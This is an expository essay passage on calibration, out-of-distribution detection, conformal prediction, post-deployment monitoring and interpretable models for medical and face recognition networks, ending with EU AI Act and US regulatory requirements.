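In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were often overconfident, and that a simple correction worked well. The program divides the totals in the last layer by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. If the totals for two categories are 4 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.95. With a temperature of 2, the totals become 2 and 0.5, and the probability drops to 0.82. The trainer picks the temperature that best fits a set of held-out cases. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy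 doesn't change.

Good calibration doesn't make a network useful, since the imaginary network that recognised only the hospital was perfectly calibrated. Calibration can also disappear when the data change. If the first hospital began treating healthier patients and only 10% of its scans showed the disease, that network would still output 0.30 for each scan.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Ideally, a network would give no answer when an input is unlike anything in its training data. A softmax can't do this by itself, because its probabilities always add up to 1. A network that chooses between pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease will divide the full probability among them even if the picture shows a bicycle.

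One remedy is to store the embeddings of the training images and measure how far each new image's embedding lies from its nearest neighbours among them. The trainer sets a distance limit, for example one that 95% of familiar validation images fall within. The program sends any image beyond that limit to a person, without an answer from the network.

This works well for bicycles but less well for subtler differences. The embedding may leave out the property that makes an image unusual, as with model metamers, which look like noise to people but which the network treats as ordinary pictures. Methods that estimate how probable an image is can also fail. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained several image generators on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the generators gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind they had learned from.

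False alarms are a further problem. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 ordinary ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings are justified, so the people who receive them may soon start to ignore them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The method works with any network, including one that nobody understands.

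1. Collect cases that the network did not train on and whose diagnosis is known. This example uses nine; a hospital would want at least several hundred.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the network gave the right diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the network did badly. Sorted, the nine scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.36, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.88.
3. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score, 0.70, becomes the limit. (If the result isn't a whole number, round it up.)
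4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

If the network gives a patient scores of 0.85 for pneumonia, 0.10 for heart failure and 0.05 for chronic lung disease, the set contains only pneumonia. If the scores are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure, and the doctor knows that the network's scores don't narrow the diagnosis to one disease.

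This works because the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, provided the patient comes from the same population as the nine earlier ones. The score therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, which would put the true diagnosis in the set. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the sets are larger and less useful.

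But the 80% is an average over patients. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 90% of younger patients and only 50% of older ones. With just nine cases, the true rate could also be well above or below 80%, depending on which nine they were.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee altogether. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and for the next ten patients the network gives the right diagnosis these probabilities:

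0.90, 0.75, 0.62, 0.45, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04

Only five of them reach 0.30, so the sets contain the right diagnosis for 50% of these patients instead of 80%. Nothing on the screen would show this drop. For example, if the last patient has pneumonia but the network gives heart failure 0.92, the set would contain only heart failure and look like a confident answer.

The hospital can restore the guarantee by repeating the procedure with patients from the new scanner, once it knows their diagnoses. Statisticians have also developed versions of the procedure that give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. These versions need a good estimate of how the mix of images has changed, and they assume that the same kind of image still indicates the same diagnosis.

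### Monitoring after release

Since conditions keep changing, companies and hospitals have to go on measuring after a system is in use. The quickest check is to count outputs. A daily count would have shown almost at once that the chest X-ray network had nearly stopped flagging edema at Stanford. But radiologists would have to reread a sample of the images to tell whether the network had got worse or the patients were healthier.

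Outcomes are more informative but take longer to measure. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out more than three years later. A screening programme that updated its software today would have to wait about two years for a full count of interval cancers.

Waymo can detect failures much faster because its cars record their surroundings, but its repairs have not always worked. In April and May 2026, its cars entered freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. According to NHTSA's report on the resulting recall, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo changed the software and resumed freeway rides from late July. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* lists eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October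 and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited this recurrence as a reason for banning the cars from freeways.

The school bus fault also continued after Waymo's repair. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents in Austin in January 2026, a month after Waymo reported the recall. In November NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That month Waymo also issued a new recall over closed freeway lanes, a problem it did not yet have a remedy for.

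Monitoring caught the freeway problem before anyone was hurt, but only after cars had repeatedly driven into places where people might be working. One update can give every car in a fleet of thousands the same fault. Very rare failures take even longer to notice. If an update doubled the death rate from one to two per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths over the next 50 million miles would rise from 0.5 to 1, and nobody could tell that increase from chance.

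Companies other than Waymo don't disclose their driverless miles, so researchers can count their crashes but can't calculate a crash rate. David Harkey, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said that the federal reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion of driverless cars.

In hospitals, missed diagnoses are the hardest errors to catch, because doctors rarely recheck a scan that both the network and the radiologist marked as clear. If an updated network misses more tumours of one kind but flags more harmless spots, the share of flagged scans may not change. The hospital may then learn of the problem only when patients come back with symptoms.

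## Whether high-stakes systems must be explainable

A hospital might prefer to use only networks whose reasoning its doctors can follow, rather than wait for patients to come back with symptoms. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for a policy of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She distinguishes interpretable models, which people can read directly, from black boxes that come with a separate explanation. Such an explanation can't match the black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

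Rudin's best example is COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending program mentioned earlier, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with three rules that a learning program found in data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for anyone who is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

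The two methods had similar error rates. Rudin suggests the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

The comparison is a good argument against COMPAS but weak evidence about X-rays, because a radiologist can't interpret the brightness of one pixel the way a judge can interpret age and earlier offences. Rudin accepts that short lists of rules don't work for pixels, but gives a general reason to expect readable models in most fields. When the data aren't enough to determine one best model, many different models do about equally well, and a large, varied set of them probably includes a readable one. Many networks are indeed equally accurate on images, such as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random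 numbers. But nobody could read any of those 50, so trainers have to build readability into the design.

### Prototypes and concepts

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues published one in 2019 that identifies 200 species of bird.

1. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of embeddings, one for each patch.
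2. During training, the program learns ten prototypes for each species. It replaces each one with the most similar patch from a real training photo, such as the head of a particular clay-coloured sparrow.
3. For a new picture, the program finds the patch closest to each prototype and turns the distance d into a similarity, ln[(d² + 1) / (d² + 0.0001)]. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7.
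4. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the similarities for each species, and the highest total wins.

A user can see which patches matched which prototypes and how much each match added to the total. The network's last step is to add up these numbers, so this explanation is faithful in a way that a heatmap may not be. The prototype version's accuracy was close to the ordinary network's, ranging from somewhat better to 3.5 percentage points worse depending on the underlying network. A 2024 version built on a vision transformer did slightly better than the ordinary transformer.

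But an ordinary deep network still computes the distances. The display shows that one head resembles another, but not whether the network compared their colour, their outline or the blurred background. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to a picture could make a head prototype match a different part of it.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates properties that people have named, then calculates its answer from those alone. Suppose a model for heart failure uses three concepts:

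| Concept | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.9 | 2 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.8 | 2 |
| Widened blood vessels | 0.3 | 1 |

With a bias of −2, the total is 1.8 + 1.6 + 0.3 − 2 = 1.7, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.85. A radiologist can correct this calculation, which a heatmap does not allow. If the radiologist finds no fluid on the X-ray and changes the fluid score from 0.8 to 0, the probability drops to 0.52.

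Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck models" in 2020. Their models graded arthritis on knee X-rays about as accurately as an ordinary network. On photos of 200 bird species, the best version got 80.1% right, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. People had to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this by having a language model propose the concepts and CLIP score each image for them. Their model got 72.0% of ImageNet photos right, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

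Named concepts can also carry information unrelated to their names, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model estimates "grey wing" at 0.8 for one species of bird and 0.9 for another. A user would read both as "yes". But if the next layer multiplies the estimate by 40 and subtracts 34, the totals are −2 and 2, and the probability of the second species is 12% for the first bird and 88% for the second. The small gap between the estimates reflects some other difference between the birds. An expert who confirms the grey wing by setting the value to 1 would raise the probability of the second species to more than 99% for either bird. In 2023 An Yan and colleagues found that when a model has a very large number of concepts, random words work almost as well as sensible descriptions.

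These designs therefore make the last step readable but leave most of the computation as it was. A readable last step can still justify losing a few points of accuracy if doctors use it to catch mistakes. But if sensitivity fell by four percentage points, the model by itself would miss 400 more of every 10,000 patients with the disease.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument against giving up accuracy to make systems explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They trusted these drugs because patients got better. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would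 stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" and concluded that medicine should demand careful tests of accuracy and benefit.

London and Rudin draw different lessons from a network that Rich Caruana and colleagues described. The network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The data supported this, but only because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which doctors could see the weight for asthma and correct it. London replied that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision it had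 not been tested for.

London's rule would have prevented the harm, but only if someone had noticed that deciding whom to send home was different from making the predictions that had been tested. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem, because the network's predictions fitted the records. A trial of sending patients home would have revealed it by putting people with asthma in danger. Doctors who can read the model can find the problem without that risk.

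Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a network may perform differently with a new scanner or after an update. Critics have also objected that an accurate system may not benefit patients, because doctors may misuse it. That is a reason to test doctors and software together, as the Swedish trial did, but not yet a reason to require explanations, which have done little to protect doctors from wrong outputs.

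### People as black boxes

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics ask more of machines than of people. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence but can't describe how the brain weighed them, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give the kind of reasons people give one another, and that an account of a machine's inner workings is usually too long and technical to help.

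Human recognition is also hard to explain. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but they can't say what about the face told them who it was. When people do give reasons, they often invent them. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left 12%. None of the shoppers mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photo they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and some justified their choice with details found only in the wrong photo.

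Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues may explain the double standard (Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society). The researchers think we demand more transparency from algorithms than from people because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

A radiologist's reasons can be useful even if they don't describe how the radiologist reached the diagnosis. If the stated reason is that the heart takes up more than half the width of the chest, a colleague can check by measuring. The radiologist can also answer questions, look again, consider something the X-ray doesn't show and change the diagnosis. A chatbot can give the same reasons, but if it also describes images it was never given, it may not have used the X-ray at all.

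The explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend also suit some systems better than others. Their examples come from car insurance, where a company can tell a customer, for instance, that driving less at night would have lowered their price. This kind of explanation does not work for a face match, because a statement such as "You would not have matched if these 300 pixels had been darker" may be true but gives an innocent suspect nothing to dispute.

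A stronger reply to the comparison is that people's errors are easier to anticipate. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is stable and similar from person to person. Hospitals and courts have learned from long experience what to expect of tired radiologists and confident witnesses. Networks vary with their data and design, and they change quickly. Hill mostly discusses threats to humanity and new kinds of discrimination, but the point also applies to recognition networks, because an image that one network classifies as a cat can look like noise to people and to other networks.

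Copies of a network also share its faults. Suppose each radiologist has a 5% chance of missing a certain kind of tumour, independently of the others. The chance that two radiologists both miss a patient's tumour is then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If two hospitals rely solely on the same network, and it misses 5% of these tumours, a second opinion leaves the chance at 5%, because both copies give the same answer to the same scan. The real difference is smaller, since faint tumours are hard for everyone and radiologists' errors therefore aren't fully independent. Zerilli and colleagues answer the worry about scale by pointing out that a supreme court's ruling also affects a whole country, and that high stakes call for strict standards whoever decides. Their answer addresses the number of people affected, but not the loss of an independent second opinion.

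Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, add that people are more responsible for what they design than for how another person's brain works. They discuss Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. Its control software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues prefer would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but engineers could prevent similar crashes only by finding the reliance on one sensor. A similar weakness in a neural network would be much harder to find by inspecting the design.

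Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard would probably be fair for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people. The best face recognition programs may already be accurate enough, but their false matches are still more common for some groups than for others.

All this justifies asking more of machines than of people, but it doesn't necessarily justify requiring an explanation of every output. Hospitals can deal with copied faults by having different networks, or a network and a person, read the same scan. Machines are also easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can run a network on the same X-ray a thousand times, hiding a different part each time, whereas a radiologist who has already seen the X-ray can't read it afresh.

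### What different people need to know

An account of the network's computation is most useful to trainers, because they can change the network. If they learn that the network relies on a metal token, they can crop the token out of the images and retrain. Even an unreliable heatmap can help, since trainers have time to test any idea they get from it.

A radiologist or detective can't retrain the system during a shift. They need to know how often outputs like the one they are looking at are wrong, which kinds of image the system fails on, and whether the current image is one of them. For a detective, knowing how often the faces of two different people reach a given match score is more useful than a map of which parts of the face affected the score.

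A patient usually wants to know what the doctors think is wrong, how sure they are, and what happens if they are mistaken. The patient may also want to know whether the doctors used software and how well it works for people of the same age and sex. If the next step is a biopsy, it will provide evidence that doesn't depend on the network.

A defendant is in a different position, because the state is using the output against a particular person who may be innocent. Good average accuracy does not help a defendant when the match has only a 4% chance of being right. The defence needs the photo police searched with, any edits they made to it, the program's version and threshold, the size of the gallery, the other candidates and a record of what investigators did next. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, who was accused of robbery, was entitled to information about the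 face recognition software and its error rates. An expert can use this information to challenge a match without knowing what any neuron in the network does.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The main requirements now apply later than originally planned. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification and law enforcement. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for medical devices.

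Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. "Interpret" could mean knowing what a score of 0.8 implies, in which case a company can comply by providing good calibration data and clear instructions. It could also mean knowing why a particular patient got 0.8, which no present tool can reliably explain for a deep network. The article's details favour the first reading. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits, but they must cover its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

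The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override an output and stop the system. A stop button is easy to add, but operators won't know when to press it if they can't recognise a wrong output.

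*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The choice of test can affect whether a system passes. The biased pneumonia model could have passed a checklist, because it came with heatmaps and doctors were free to disagree with it. But the experiment showed that many doctors followed its mistakes.

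Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to search for a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two suitably trained and authorised people must have "separately verified and confirmed" it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's introduction, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one checks at a passport gate.

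If two reviewers would each wrongly confirm a lookalike 30% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would do so only 9% of the time. But they are comparing the same two similar faces, so the real figure is probably higher. The rule also doesn't require anyone to check an alibi. *Article 14* exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate, so people who could be detained may not get it.

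Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the organisation that used the system has to provide them. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed parts, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems under Annex III, and the rules that define this group don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Most diagnostic software falls under the rules for medical devices instead, so a patient whose X-ray it misread would usually have no right under Article 86.

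Present tools can meet much of Article 86 if courts read it literally. A police force could tell a suspect that software ranked their photo first among eight candidates and that two officers then confirmed the match, but it could not say what made the software rank that photo first. A court might ask for more. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related right in data protection law, after a customer was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that handing over a complex formula isn't enough, and suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is feasible when the data are income or age, but much less feasible when they are an image of a face.

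### The American rules

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if doctors can "independently review the basis for such recommendations". The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, even if doctors can follow its reasoning. The FDA therefore has to judge recognition networks mainly by evidence that they are safe and work as intended.

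Principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024 define transparency as communicating a system's intended use, development, "performance and, when available, logic". The phrase "when available" allows for cases where a company has no logic to show. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that companies describe the training data, known limitations and results for different patient groups. Separate FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a company get advance approval for planned updates if it sets out how it will test them. None of these documents makes approval depend on explaining individual outputs. Companies can follow them with present methods, but doing so won't reveal that a system relies on a shortcut if the shortcut also works in the test data.

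The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't set a fixed level or require a person to approve each target. It also requires realistic testing and an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". An interface can meet that standard by clearly showing whether the weapon is active and how to switch it off, even if nobody knows how the weapon's network recognises a tank.

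A commander can judge where and when to activate such a weapon if tests have shown how it behaves in similar conditions. But the other side will try to make the conditions different, for example by disguising tanks or making ambulances look like tanks. Good test results are therefore a weaker substitute for understanding the system on a battlefield than in a radiology department, where opponents rarely alter the images on purpose.
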